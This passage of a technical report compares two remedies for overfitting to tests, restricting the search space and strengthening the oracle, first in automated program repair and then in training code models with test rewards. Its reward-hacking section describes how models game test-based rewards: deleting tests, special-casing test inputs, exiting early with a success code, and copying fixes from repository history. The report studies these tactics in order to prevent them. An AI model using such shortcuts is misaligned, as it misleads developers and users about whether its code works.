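# Restricting the Search Space or Strengthening the Oracle: Two Responses to Overfitting on Tests

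## How a search for passing code ends in wrong code

A search for code that passes a set of tests overfits on those tests when it finds code that passes them but is still wrong. Programmers check most software with tests, each of which runs the program on some input and compares the result with the expected one. A program's test suite, the collection of its tests, covers only a few of the inputs the program will receive, so code can handle those inputs correctly and still fail on others.

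Researchers first met the problem in automated program repair, which builds tools that fix defects without a programmer. It has returned now that developers train language models to write code by running tests on their output and using the results as a reward. In both settings, the search space is the set of outputs (patches, programs or actions) that the tool or model can produce. The oracle is whatever decides that an output is acceptable, here usually a test suite and the scripts that run it.

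### Generate-and-validate repair

The most widely studied repair tools generate candidate patches and validate them by testing. Such a tool starts from a faulty program and its test suite. At least one test fails, and this shows the defect; the other tests pass, and they record behaviour that a fix has to preserve. GenProg, an early and influential tool for programs in C, works as follows in the account that Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) gave of it:

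1. Fault localization. GenProg runs the tests and logs which statements each of them executes. A statement that only the failing test executes gets a weight of 1.0. If a passing test executes it too, the weight drops to something like 0.01, and statements that the failing test never reaches get zero. The higher the weight, the likelier an edit at that spot.
2. Candidate edits. GenProg deletes a statement, inserts another one after it, or swaps two. It writes no new code. Whatever it inserts is a copy from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably remembered it in another.
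3. Scoring. GenProg runs the tests on each candidate and adds up the passes. High scorers survive, exchange parts with one another and undergo further edits.
4. Acceptance. The search stops when a candidate passes every test, or when time runs out. GenProg then strips away any edits that the passing result does not need.

An example from Le Goues and colleagues shows why the tool needs passing tests. An attacker can crash a web server by sending it a malformed request. A version of the server that ignores all requests doesn't crash, so it passes the test for the bug. A second test, which fetches a page and compares it with the original, rules this version out. The quality of the repair therefore depends on whether someone thought to write that second test.

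### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A hypothetical function should reject any withdrawal larger than the account balance. The programmer typed `>=` instead of `>`, so the function also rejects a withdrawal of the full balance.

```
int withdraw(int balance, int amount) {
    if (amount >= balance)
        return REFUSED;
    return balance - amount;
}
```

In the suite's three tests, `withdraw(100, 30)` correctly returns 70 and `withdraw(100, 99)` correctly returns 1, but `withdraw(100, 100)` returns `REFUSED` instead of 0. Only the failing test reaches the line `return REFUSED`, so fault localization gives that line the highest weight. Deleting it disables the check, and the function then subtracts whatever amount the customer requests. All three tests pass and the search ends, but a customer with 100 in the account can now withdraw 500.

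In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch plausible if it passes every test in the suite used to accept it. A correct patch fixes the defect and breaks nothing else; researchers usually judge this by comparing the patch with the developer's own accepted solution, the reference fix. An overfitting patch is plausible but incorrect. Changing `>=` to `>` gives a correct patch here, while the deletion overfits. GenProg could not make the correct change directly, because it edits whole statements and not the expressions inside them. It would have to find a suitable check elsewhere in the program and copy it. It can always make the deletion, and 104 of the 110 plausible GenProg patches that Qi and colleagues examined amounted to deleting functionality.

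Yu and Danglot (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, distinguish two ways in which a patch can overfit. It may introduce a regression, as the deletion does by stopping the function from refusing overdrafts. Or it may fix the defect incompletely. For example, a patch that returns 0 whenever balance and amount are both 100 passes the three tests, but a customer with 50 still cannot take out 50. Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Automated Program Repair*, give an extreme example in which a function that classifies triangles is "repaired" into a list of the tested triangles and their expected answers. They note that real tools more often disable or delete code that the tests barely exercise.

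A patch can also pass a test suite without producing the right outputs. When Qi and colleagues reexamined GenProg's published successes, they found that some acceptance scripts checked only whether the program exited with the success code, not what it output. For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg had reportedly repaired, none of the patches gave the right outputs even on the inputs in the suite.

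### Scoring patches on tests the tool never saw

We cannot tell how many plausible patches overfit just by counting them. To measure this, Smith, Barr and colleagues used two independent test suites for each program in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They let the repair tool use one suite and scored its patches on the other. Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data for the same reason.

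The programs came from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. Students had six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers, and could submit drafts as often as they liked. These drafts included 998 distinct faulty versions. The instructor wrote one test suite from the specification, with six to nine tests per assignment. The researchers built the other mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses code to generate inputs for it, so that the tests covered every branch of the instructor's model solution.

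The main experiment compared two tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. TrpAutoRepair tries single edits at random and drops a candidate at its first failed test. Both tools worked on 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others, using either the instructor's full suite or a random quarter, half or three quarters of it. With four suite sizes and 20 random seeds, each tool made 62,240 repair attempts. GenProg found a plausible patch for 466 of the versions and TrpAutoRepair for 444. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

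A faulty program already passes some held-out tests, so it is more informative to compare the patched program with the original. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair's patch often made it worse, and GenProg's patches did not substantially improve it. Smaller suites led to worse patches. The origin of the tests mattered most. Overfitting increased sharply when the tools used the KLEE suite for repair and the patches were checked against the instructor's tests.

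One student's median function failed one of the six KLEE tests and one of the instructor's seven. GenProg used the KLEE tests to produce a patch that returns the third number in nearly every case where the second is smaller than the first. Only one KLEE test, `med(2, 0, 1)`, has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. The patched function passes all six KLEE tests but fails two of the instructor's, one more than the original.

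Smith and colleagues also tried some simple remedies. Trimming a patch to its smallest working form made no measurable difference. Running several of GenProg's patches for the same defect and taking the majority answer did not help either. The students also overfitted, although they saw only how many tests their code had passed, not the tests themselves. The researchers found no significant difference between the students' final submissions and the tools' patches.

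Homework programs are a weak basis for conclusions about large software. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to 357 defects from five open-source Java projects. Four tools together patched 106 of the defects, and for 71 of these the researchers built a thorough second suite, using the developers' repaired code to supply the expected answers. The share of patches that passed the whole second suite ranged from 13.8% for PAR to 46.1% for the newer SimFix. The average patch passed about 96% of the tests in the second suite, which is less than the 98.3% that the defective programs passed before repair. If anything, these figures overstate the tools' success, since a patch can pass a second finite suite and still be wrong.

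### Test results as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores for coding models can come from many signals, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on these signals. Tests are attractive because they run automatically, take little compute and give a definite result.

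Developers usually mine the training tasks from public repositories. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes each task as having a base commit (the repository as it stood before a known fix), an issue description, and hidden tests. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code. When it stops, the test harness (the scripts and settings that run the tests and report the result) runs the hidden tests on the resulting repository. These include fail-to-pass tests, which fail at the base commit and pass after the fix, and so check the requested change. They also include pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing behaviour survives. The two kinds correspond exactly to the failing and passing tests that a repair tool starts from.

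Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call an all-or-nothing reward the standard recipe. Let *o*ₜ(*s*) be 1 if the final repository state *s* passes test *t*, and 0 if it fails. With *m* tests the reward is

*R*(*s*) = *o*₁(*s*) × *o*₂(*s*) × … × *o*ₘ(*s*),

which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. To turn this number into a change in the model, the training program has the model attempt the same task several times. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues use by default, each attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts is its advantage. Training then raises the probability of the steps in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative.

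Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and each failing one has 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. If one passing attempt is a correct fix and the other deletes a check, both still get 6/7, so training reinforces both. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The recipe does improve models. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it raised the share of issues that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved in a single attempt from 26.0% to 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that also uses tests to measure success. But when they gave partial credit by rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed, performance soon collapsed. Most tests in a typical task are pass-to-pass, so a model can get most of that reward by leaving the program unchanged.

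### Passing tests as a proxy

People want correct code, and in both settings passing the tests is a measurable proxy for it. A finite test suite checks a program's behaviour only on the inputs it contains, and many programs agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. Motwani and colleagues point out that a repair tool's search space typically holds many patches that pass and relatively few that are equivalent to the developer's, and that the tool cannot determine which to return. A training program that receives only pass or fail results has the same limitation.

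*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) identifies a further source of mismatch in training tasks. The team's pipeline splits a merged code change into a fix and its tests, then confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. This check shows that the tests can distinguish the two versions of the program, but not that they match the written task, whose real purpose may depend on project conventions or unrecorded conversations. The tests may therefore accept wrong solutions, which training then reinforces, or reject correct ones, which training penalizes.

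Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* lists known methods, including changing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. The last would also have satisfied the faulty GenProg scripts. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found such special cases in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Two patches passed the tests this way. One skips the exact path that the test checks, and the other recognizes the random seeds that the test uses and looks up the answers in a table, much as the "repaired" triangle function does. When a language model tried to exploit the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it passed them on 22.4% of the tasks with a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix.

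### Two responses

Researchers can restrict the search space so that the tool or model cannot produce some wrong outputs. The program repair tool PAR builds every candidate patch from 12 templates based on human developers' fixes; one template inserts a check for a missing value. When training the language model MiMo, its developers remove every commit later than the base commit from a task's repository so that the model cannot copy the fix from the project's history (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026).

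They can also strengthen the oracle, so that wrong outputs the search still reaches no longer pass. In program repair, a system called Opad adds tests by fuzzing, the automatic generation of large numbers of unusual inputs. *Astor* (2018) reports that Opad filtered out 321 of 427 overfitting patches from several tools. For model training, Rajan had a language model write new tests against 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data and ran each test on both the wrong fix and the reference fix. For 290 of the 324, this produced a test that only the reference fix passes.

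## Both responses as filters on the same candidates

Restricting the search space and strengthening the oracle both remove candidates that the search would otherwise return. A small illustrative model lets us compare them. Its numbers are made up, except for the starting odds.

Consider all the plausible patches that a tool could find for one defect. Let *C* be the number of correct ones and *I* the number of incorrect ones. A filter keeps a fraction *kC* of the correct patches and a fraction *kI* of the incorrect ones, so the odds of a correct patch go from *C* : *I* to

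(*kC* × *C*) : (*kI* × *I*).

The filter multiplies the odds by *kC*/*kI*, whether it is a ban on certain edits or a new test. The odds improve whenever *kC* is larger than *kI*, so a filter can be worth having even if it throws away some correct patches.

Suppose there are 2 correct patches and 600 incorrect ones, so about 0.3% are correct. This proportion is realistic. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted 8 correct patches among 2,558 plausible ones for the repair tool SPR, excluding the one program with a very large test suite. A restriction that removes three quarters of the incorrect patches and none of the correct ones multiplies the odds that a remaining patch is correct by 4. New tests that remove 95% of the incorrect patches multiply those odds by 20. If the two work independently, together they multiply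 the odds by 80.

| Filter | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 600 | 0.3% |
| Restriction | 2 | 150 | 1.3% |
| New tests | 2 | 30 | 6.3% |
| Both, if independent | 2 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Both, if the tests already reject everything the restriction forbids | 2 | 30 | 6.3% |

Even with both filters working independently, nearly four wrong patches remain for each correct one, so a tool that picks one at random will usually pick a wrong one.

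Searching for longer does not solve this. If a tool draws candidates at random, drawing more does not change the odds that a passing candidate is correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined language models that keep writing programs until one passes the unit tests, and found that weaker models cannot catch up with stronger ones this way if the tests let wrong programs through. Over a set of tasks, the odds can even get worse, because the easy tasks need only a few attempts and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on the harder tasks that remain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its rate of wrong programs that pass, using three coding benchmarks.

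The model also assumes a fixed pool of candidates, whereas a language model in training changes what it produces as it learns.

### Overlap between filters

The restriction and the tests are independent if the tests reject the same share of the patches that the restriction forbids as of those it allows. In the example, the restriction removes 450 of the 600 incorrect patches and the tests remove 570, so both must remove at least 420 of the same patches. No incorrect patch survives if the overlap is exactly 420, and the restriction adds nothing to the tests if it is 450. Under independence, the overlap is 427.5.

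*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tests several filters on 139 patches that repair tools had produced for Java programs, 29 of them correct and 110 incorrect. One filter consists of the seven "anti-patterns" from *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues), which are rules against suspicious edits, such as deleting an if-statement or inserting a condition that is always true. Another, introduced in the 2017 paper, compares how the program runs before and after the patch.

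The anti-patterns removed 27 incorrect patches and 1 correct one. The behaviour filter removed 62 incorrect patches and no correct ones. If the two filters were independent, about 36 incorrect patches would survive both. The actual number is 34, because both filters removed only 13 of the same patches. Applying both would change the odds of a patch being correct from 29:110 to 28:34, raising the share of correct patches from 21% to 45%. Multiplying the two effects therefore gives nearly the right answer here, and a difference of two patches is too small to show that the filters complement each other.

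This will not always work so well. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general case for methods of finding faults in a program, and their argument carries over to wrong patches. Let *a*(*i*) be the chance that filter A misses wrong patch *i*, and *b*(*i*) the chance that filter B misses it. Assume that, for any given patch, the two filters succeed or fail separately. The share of wrong patches that survive both is then

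average of *a*(*i*) × *b*(*i*) = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

If the same wrong patches are hard for both filters to reject, the covariance is positive and more of them survive than independence would predict. The covariance is negative, and fewer survive, if one filter is strong where the other is weak. Applying the same kind of filter twice can never leave fewer wrong patches than independence would predict, because the covariance of *a* with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative.

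Suppose a batch of random tests always catches 300 of the 600 wrong patches and has a 10% chance of missing each of the others. On average, it leaves 30 wrong patches, or 5%. These all belong to the harder group, so a second batch of the same kind leaves 3 on average, rather than the 1.5 that another 95% reduction would leave. A restriction is a different kind of filter from a test, so it may overlap less with the first batch. But if it mainly forbids crude deletions, which a few good tests would also expose, it may add little.

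### Losing every correct answer

A perfect filter would have *kC* = 1 and *kI* = 0. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call a test oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

A tool cannot return a correct patch if its search space contains none (*C* = 0). Long and Rinard studied 69 defects in eight large programs, with 16 versions of the search space for each defect. For 45 of the defects, none of these spaces contained a correct patch. A filter can then help only by removing all the wrong patches, so that the tool returns nothing. This is still useful, since a programmer is better off with no patch than with a misleading one. Long and Rinard report that with at most two more tests per defect, GenProg would produce only the five correct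 patches in its search space.

The other way is to reject a correct candidate. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 faults in the checks of a benchmark for coding agents. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work, and only 2 made them accept incorrect work. Some of the checks set thresholds that no solution could reach. In 27 of the 28 cases, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

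Restrictions can also reject correct patches. When *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) applied the anti-patterns to the output of PraPR, another repair tool, up to 27.8% more correct patches ranked first, but up to 9.3% of the correct patches disappeared. An average like this can include defects that lose every correct patch. Of the 24 defects for which Long and Rinard found correct patches, 15 never had more than one in any search space, and none had more than four. If a defect has only one correct patch, *kC* for that defect is either 1 or 0.

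### Exchanging tests for a smaller space

Widening the search space makes it less likely to leave out the answer, but requires more tests. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) made this tradeoff precise for program synthesis, in which a tool writes a program from scratch to meet a logical specification, using only the expressions a given grammar allows. Their "potential for overfitting", the *I* of the model above, is the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples seen so far but violate the specification. They prove that enlarging the grammar never lowers this number, since the larger grammar still contains every expression in the smaller one. Adding an example never raises it, since any expression that fits the larger set of examples also fits the smaller set.

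A small case shows how one response can substitute for the other. There are 16 functions that take a whole number from 0 to 3 and answer yes or no, and suppose the correct one answers yes only for 2 and 3. Each example halves the number of functions that fit, so two examples leave 4 candidates, 3 of them wrong, and it takes all four examples to identify the correct one. If the search space is restricted to functions that answer yes from some threshold upwards, only 5 candidates remain, and two examples, no for 1 and yes for 2, are enough. However, if the correct function answered yes only for 1 and 3, the restricted space would not contain it.

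Padhi and colleagues describe the two extremes of how expressive a grammar can be. A grammar that can express only one function needs no examples but solves very few problems. If a grammar can express every function, every tool has some problem that it can't solve without an example for every possible input.

### Form, behaviour and what a filter requires

A restriction filters outputs by their form or how they were produced, while a test filters them by what the program does. One of the anti-patterns forbids deleting return statements, so without any new test it blocks the patch to the faulty withdrawal function that deletes `return REFUSED`. But it would allow a patch that changes the line to `return balance - amount`, which has the same effect. A test that `withdraw(100, 500)` must return `REFUSED` rejects both patches, but it would miss one that refuses only withdrawals of exactly 500.

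Checking a patch's form takes little computation, because the tool does not have to run the program. Tan and colleagues built their rules into GenProg and SPR, so that the tools drop a forbidden edit before testing it. This cut the number of candidates by 40% for GenProg and 28% for SPR. In cases where a tool found the same patch with and without the rules, the rules made GenProg 1.42 times as fast on average and SPR 1.69 times as fast.

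Experiments by Padhi and colleagues separate two reasons why a smaller space saves time: there are fewer expressions to search, and there is less overfitting. In each round, the tools they studied propose an expression that fits the examples, and a verifier either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, which becomes a new example. Overfitting therefore adds rounds instead of producing wrong answers. One tool, LoopInvGen, solved one problem in 0.32 seconds and 19 rounds with a grammar that allows comparisons between numbers. With full integer arithmetic it took 68 seconds and 88 rounds, and with a grammar limited to equalities it failed. Over 180 problems, 67% of the slowdowns with a richer grammar occurred with no change in the number of rounds, so the main cause was the size of the space. In another 27% the number of rounds rose, which suggests overfitting.

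Better tests can also save time. Long and Rinard point out that a tool has to run the whole suite on a wrong patch that passes, but can drop a wrong patch as soon as it fails a test.

Tests are hard to write mainly because somebody has to know the right answer. A computer can generate thousands of inputs, but it usually cannot tell what the program should do with them. Barr and colleagues describe some exceptions. A crash is almost always wrong, whatever the program is for. An earlier version of the program may supply the expected output, or the outputs for different inputs may be related in a known way. Otherwise the answer has to come from a specification or a person.

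Xiong and colleagues tried to filter patches without an oracle for new inputs. Their filter assumes that a correct patch changes the execution of failing tests a lot and that of passing tests very little. It classifies a new input as passing or failing by comparing its run with those of the existing tests. The filter worked well on patches generated by repair tools, but it also rejected 16 of 194 correct patches by human developers, all of which had substantially changed the statements that run during passing tests.

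Restrictions also require knowledge, but of a more general kind. Tan and colleagues derived seven rules by inspecting wrong patches from two tools, and these rules apply to any C program without anyone having to work out what that program should return.

### Is a restriction just another oracle?

If an oracle is whatever decides that an output is acceptable, a rule about the form of a patch seems to qualify. It does qualify when it is applied to finished patches, as when Xiong and colleagues used the anti-patterns to remove patches from a list. Building the rule into the search need not change much either. If a tool tries candidates in a fixed order and has unlimited time, it will return the same patch whether it skips the forbidden ones or tests and then rejects them. Skipping them saves time, however, so under a time limit the tool gets further down the list.

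The objection is weaker when a tool builds its output step by step and the restriction blocks some of the steps. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with a language model that writes strings one character at a time. A grammar allows 17 strings, all equally likely under the model, and only 00000 begins with 0. If we let the model write freely and discard invalid strings, each of the 17 has a probability of 1/17. If we instead block every invalid character as the model writes, it still begins with 0 half the time and then has to continue with zeros, so the probability of 00000 rises to 1/2.

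If 00000 were a wrong program and the other 16 were correct, filtering finished strings would give odds of 16:1 in favor of a correct program, and blocking steps would give 1:1. Both methods forbid the same strings, so *kC* and *kI*, which only count the remaining candidates, cannot explain the difference. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that discarding invalid outputs once they are finished preserves the model's relative preferences among the valid ones but may take very many attempts, while blocking steps is efficient but distorts those preferences.

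The objection fails when a restriction prevents an action that would leave no trace in the finished output. MiMo's developers delete later commits from a repository so that the model cannot copy the fix. A copied fix is identical to the reference fix, so no test of its behaviour or rule about its form can detect the copying. An oracle could search a log of the model's commands and reject attempts that show signs of copying, but it would have to recognize every way of reading the history, whereas deleting the commits leaves no fix to read. Similarly, adding tests to a file doesn't help if the model can delete the file, so the remedy is to remove its permission to do so.

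## Restricting what a repair tool may produce

Much of the case for restricting repair tools comes from Qi and colleagues' finding that 104 of 110 plausible GenProg patches amount to deleting functionality. Each has the same effect as removing one statement or block, or as inserting one `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it. Such patches also made up 37 of 44 from RSRepair, a related tool that Smith and colleagues tested under the name TrpAutoRepair, and 22 of 27 from AE, a version of GenProg that searches without random choices.

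Deletion succeeds so often because the failing test may be the only one that runs the faulty feature. If the tool removes the feature, the failing test can pass and no other test fails. For example, the image library libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow. Its suite tested a case where the check fired by mistake, but no case where it needed to fire. The tools' patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run their own code. Other patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Some deletions do less harm, such as one that lets a web server start despite an unknown setting in its configuration file.

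### A tool that can only delete

Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a repair tool that only removes functionality. Kali takes the 500 statements that fault localization ranks highest and first tries forcing if-conditions to true or false, then inserting `return` statements, and finally deleting statements. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, whereas GenProg and its relatives seem to have tens of thousands. Kali usually finds a patch within tens of minutes.

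On GenProg's benchmark of 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. AE had the same totals, and GenProg had 18 plausible and 2 correct. For two of the three defects Kali fixed correctly, the developer's fix was also just to delete an if-statement.

Kali therefore did at least as well as two much more elaborate tools, but for each of the three, only one patched defect in nine had a correct patch. Kali's far smaller search space did not improve this share, because it keeps exactly the edits that weak tests let through. Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as clues rather than as fixes, since many of them change the same line or function as the developer's fix.

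Results for Java look similar. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) examined 84 patches from three tools, including Java versions of GenProg and Kali, judged 11 correct, and left 12 undecided. A later collection of Java patches in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) includes 43 from another version of Kali, of which 3 are correct.

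### Seven forbidden edits

One way to restrict a tool is to list the edits it may make, as PAR does with its templates. Tan and colleagues objected that a fixed list can leave out the right fix, so they listed forbidden edits instead.

They compared wrong patches from GenProg and SPR with correct patches by the tools and by developers, and looked for visible features that set the wrong ones apart. They found 14. Every wrong patch had at least one of these features, and almost no correct patch had any. The commonest feature in GenProg's wrong patches, at 28%, was the deletion of an if-statement. In SPR's, at 39%, it was a new condition that can never be true, which disables the code it controls. Tan and colleagues then merged the 14 features into seven rules, the anti-patterns. A tool that follows them may not:

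1. delete a `return`, an exit call, an assertion, or a call to a function with "error" in its name;
2. delete an if-statement, a switch or a loop;
3. delete the only statement in a block;
4. delete an assignment to a variable that a following if-statement tests;
5. delete an assignment in a loop to a variable that decides when the loop ends;
6. insert a `return` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block;
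7. insert a condition that is always true or always false.

Most of the rules address a particular weakness in test suites. For example, some tests check only whether a program exits normally, and Rule 1 prevents a tool from passing them by deleting the line that reports failure. Rule 6 prevents patches that detect the failing test and return its expected answer early.

When the tool proposes a deletion, the filter rejects it if the statement is an exit, a control statement or the only one in its block. If the statement is an assignment, the filter also checks whether a later if-statement or the surrounding loop depends on the variable. The filter rejects an inserted exit that would not come last in its block. SPR produces its conditions at a later stage, so the modified version checks whether each one is trivial just before testing it. A condition is trivial if it is a constant, if it is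 true or false by logic alone, as in `x || y || !y`, or if program analysis shows that its value can never change.

Although the rules removed 40% of GenProg's candidates and 28% of SPR's, they changed the final results very little. Tan and colleagues counted one patch per defect:

| Tool | Defects with a correct patch | Defects with only a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 3 | 73 |
| GenProg with the rules | 2 | 70 |
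| SPR | 12 | 59 |
| SPR with the rules | 13 | 57 |

When the filter removed the wrong patch that a tool would have returned, the search usually went on to find another wrong patch. But the new patches tended to be less destructive, removing less code than the old ones for 19 defects with GenProg and 10 with SPR, and they were more often in the right place. The counts of correct patches may be slightly low because Tan and colleagues accepted a patch as correct only if it nearly matched the developer's. The two tools' results are not directly comparable, since GenProg ran with the old acceptance scripts, which often checked only the exit code, while SPR ran with corrected ones.

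About half of these defects come from GenProg's benchmark, where Tan and colleagues also found the wrong patches behind the rules. The other half come from CoREBench, a separate collection of defects in four widely used C programs, so they provide a fairer test. SPR can return several patches for one defect. It found no correct patches on CoREBench, but the rules cut the number of wrong ones from 87 to 54, so a programmer would have had over a third fewer to read. However, SPR still returned wrong patches for 34 defects, the same number as without the rules.

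### Banning deletion altogether

Five of the seven rules concern deletion, so a simpler approach might be to remove the tool's delete operation. Tan and colleagues tested this on CoREBench, using a version of GenProg without a delete operation. It produced the same patch as the version with the seven rules for 12 defects, but usually did worse on the others. The version with the rules found the right place to edit for seven more defects, and for five defects it removed less of the program than the version without a delete operation.

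The reason is that GenProg can still insert statements. Without the delete operation, it sometimes copied a `return` from elsewhere in the program and placed it early in a function. The resulting patches skipped many lines at once, effectively removing even more code than before the ban on deletion. Rule 6 blocks this particular kind of insertion.

### Choosing a richer space

A tool also needs correct patches in its search space, and GenProg's has few. Long and Rinard designed SPR's search space around common kinds of repair (*Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*). SPR can tighten or loosen an existing condition, make a statement run only under a new condition, or insert a conditional `return`, `break` or `goto`. It can also initialize memory, replace a variable, constant or function call, and copy a statement while changing one of its values.

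Many of these edits need a condition, and there are too many possible conditions to test one by one. SPR therefore starts with a placeholder that can return true or false each time the program reaches it, and runs the failing test repeatedly with different sequences of results. If no sequence it tries makes the test pass, SPR drops all the patches that the placeholder stands for. If one does, SPR records the values of the program's variables at each result and looks for a real condition that gives the same results. This can make SPR's search space a hundred times smaller.

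Of the 105 defects in the benchmark, 36 are deliberate changes by developers rather than bug fixes. SPR's search space contains a correct patch for 19 of the remaining 69. GenProg had found a correct patch for only one of the 69.

### What happens when the space grows

Long and Rinard then asked whether an even larger space would be better. Their search-space study used SPR and Prophet, a successor that searches the same space in a different order. Long and Rinard varied three things:

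- The number of statements that the tool may edit, starting from the top of the fault localization list. The baseline is 200, and they also tried 100, 300 and 2,000.
- The conditions that it may write. The baseline allows only tests of whether a variable equals some constant or differs from it. The extension adds "less than" and "greater than", and also comparisons between two variables.
- The values that it may substitute. The baseline replaces one variable or constant with another. The extension also allows short expressions, such as a sum of two variables.

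Turning each extension on or off gives 16 configurations. In each configuration, the researchers ran both tools for up to 12 hours on every defect that had a correct patch in at least one of the spaces.

In the withdrawal function from the beginning of this report, the faulty check is `amount >= balance`, which SPR can tighten by adding a second condition with "and". In the baseline space, that condition can compare a variable only with a value it had in the failing test, where `amount` and `balance` were both 100. Adding `balance != 100` passes all three tests but lets a customer with 100 withdraw 500. Adding `amount != 100` also passes, but lets a customer with 50 withdraw 100. No patch of this kind is correct. The extension to richer conditions adds a correct one, `amount > balance`, but also five that pass the tests and are wrong: `balance < 100`, `balance > 100`, `amount < 100`, `amount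 > 100` and `amount < balance`.

The widest space contained a correct patch for 24 of the 69 real defects, up from 19. Four of the five additional defects needed an edit to a statement ranked below the top 200. But Prophet returned a correct patch first for 6 defects, down from 15, and SPR for 7, down from 11. None of the 16 configurations did better than the baseline for either tool.

The table gives Prophet's results for five configurations, summing the figures that Long and Rinard list separately for PHP and the other programs. It covers only defects with a correct patch in the search space.

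| Search space | Correct patch in the space | Correct patch first | Wrong patch first | No patch in 12 hours | Correct patch found at any time in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 200 statements (baseline) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| 200, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 2,000, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 10 |

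### Wrong patches and lack of time

Long and Rinard attribute the decline to wrong patches that pass the tests and block the correct one, and to the tool running out of time. The two kinds of extension separate these effects fairly well.

Richer conditions mainly cause blocking. With 200 statements, the search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects with or without them, and Prophet always found some plausible patch in time. But richer conditions raised the number of plausible patches it found from 2,849 to 11,415, and the number of defects for which a wrong patch came first from four to eight.

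Considering more statements mainly took more time. Raising the number from 200 to 2,000 made the search space more than eleven times as large. A wrong patch came first for only one more defect, but for four defects Prophet found nothing within 12 hours. It also found fewer plausible patches, 1,346 instead of 2,849, because it spent so much time on candidates that failed.

The last column shows that search time matters more than the count of empty searches suggests. Each search continued after finding its first plausible patch. In the widest space, a wrong patch came first for 11 defects, and Prophet later reached a correct patch for only 4 of them. For the other 7, the search ran out of time before reaching the correct patch. If a perfect test suite had rejected every wrong patch without making the search faster, Prophet would have returned 10 correct patches from the widest space and 18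 from the baseline. In practice, better tests would also speed up the search, but the gap they would have to close is large.

Narrowing the space below the baseline did not help either. With 100 statements, three defects lost their only correct patches and Prophet's successes fell to 12. The best size for these tools is therefore somewhere in the middle. The exact size is less certain, because Long and Rinard had already evaluated both tools on these defects with the baseline setting, and the design may suit this benchmark better than others.

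### Ranking as a soft restriction

A repair tool that stops at the first plausible patch never returns a candidate that comes after it. Trying suspicious candidates last can therefore have much the same effect as forbidding them, but the tool can still return one if no earlier candidate passes the tests.

SPR tries patches in an order that its developers set by hand. It starts with patches that only change an existing condition, then tries patches that put new conditions around code, and later those that replace or insert other statements. Within each group, it tries patches in the order of the fault localization list.

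Prophet learns how to order candidate patches from patches that human developers wrote. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, describe each candidate by a list of yes-or-no features. Some features record what kind of edit the patch makes and what kinds of statements surround it. Others record how the program already uses the variables in the patch, such as whether a variable in a new condition is a parameter of the function. The features don't depend on the names in a particular program, so Prophet can learn from some projects and apply the result to others. To repair PHP, it learned from seven other projects.

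For an edit *m* at location *ℓ*, the score is proportional to

(1 − *β*)ʳ × exp(*φ* · *θ*),

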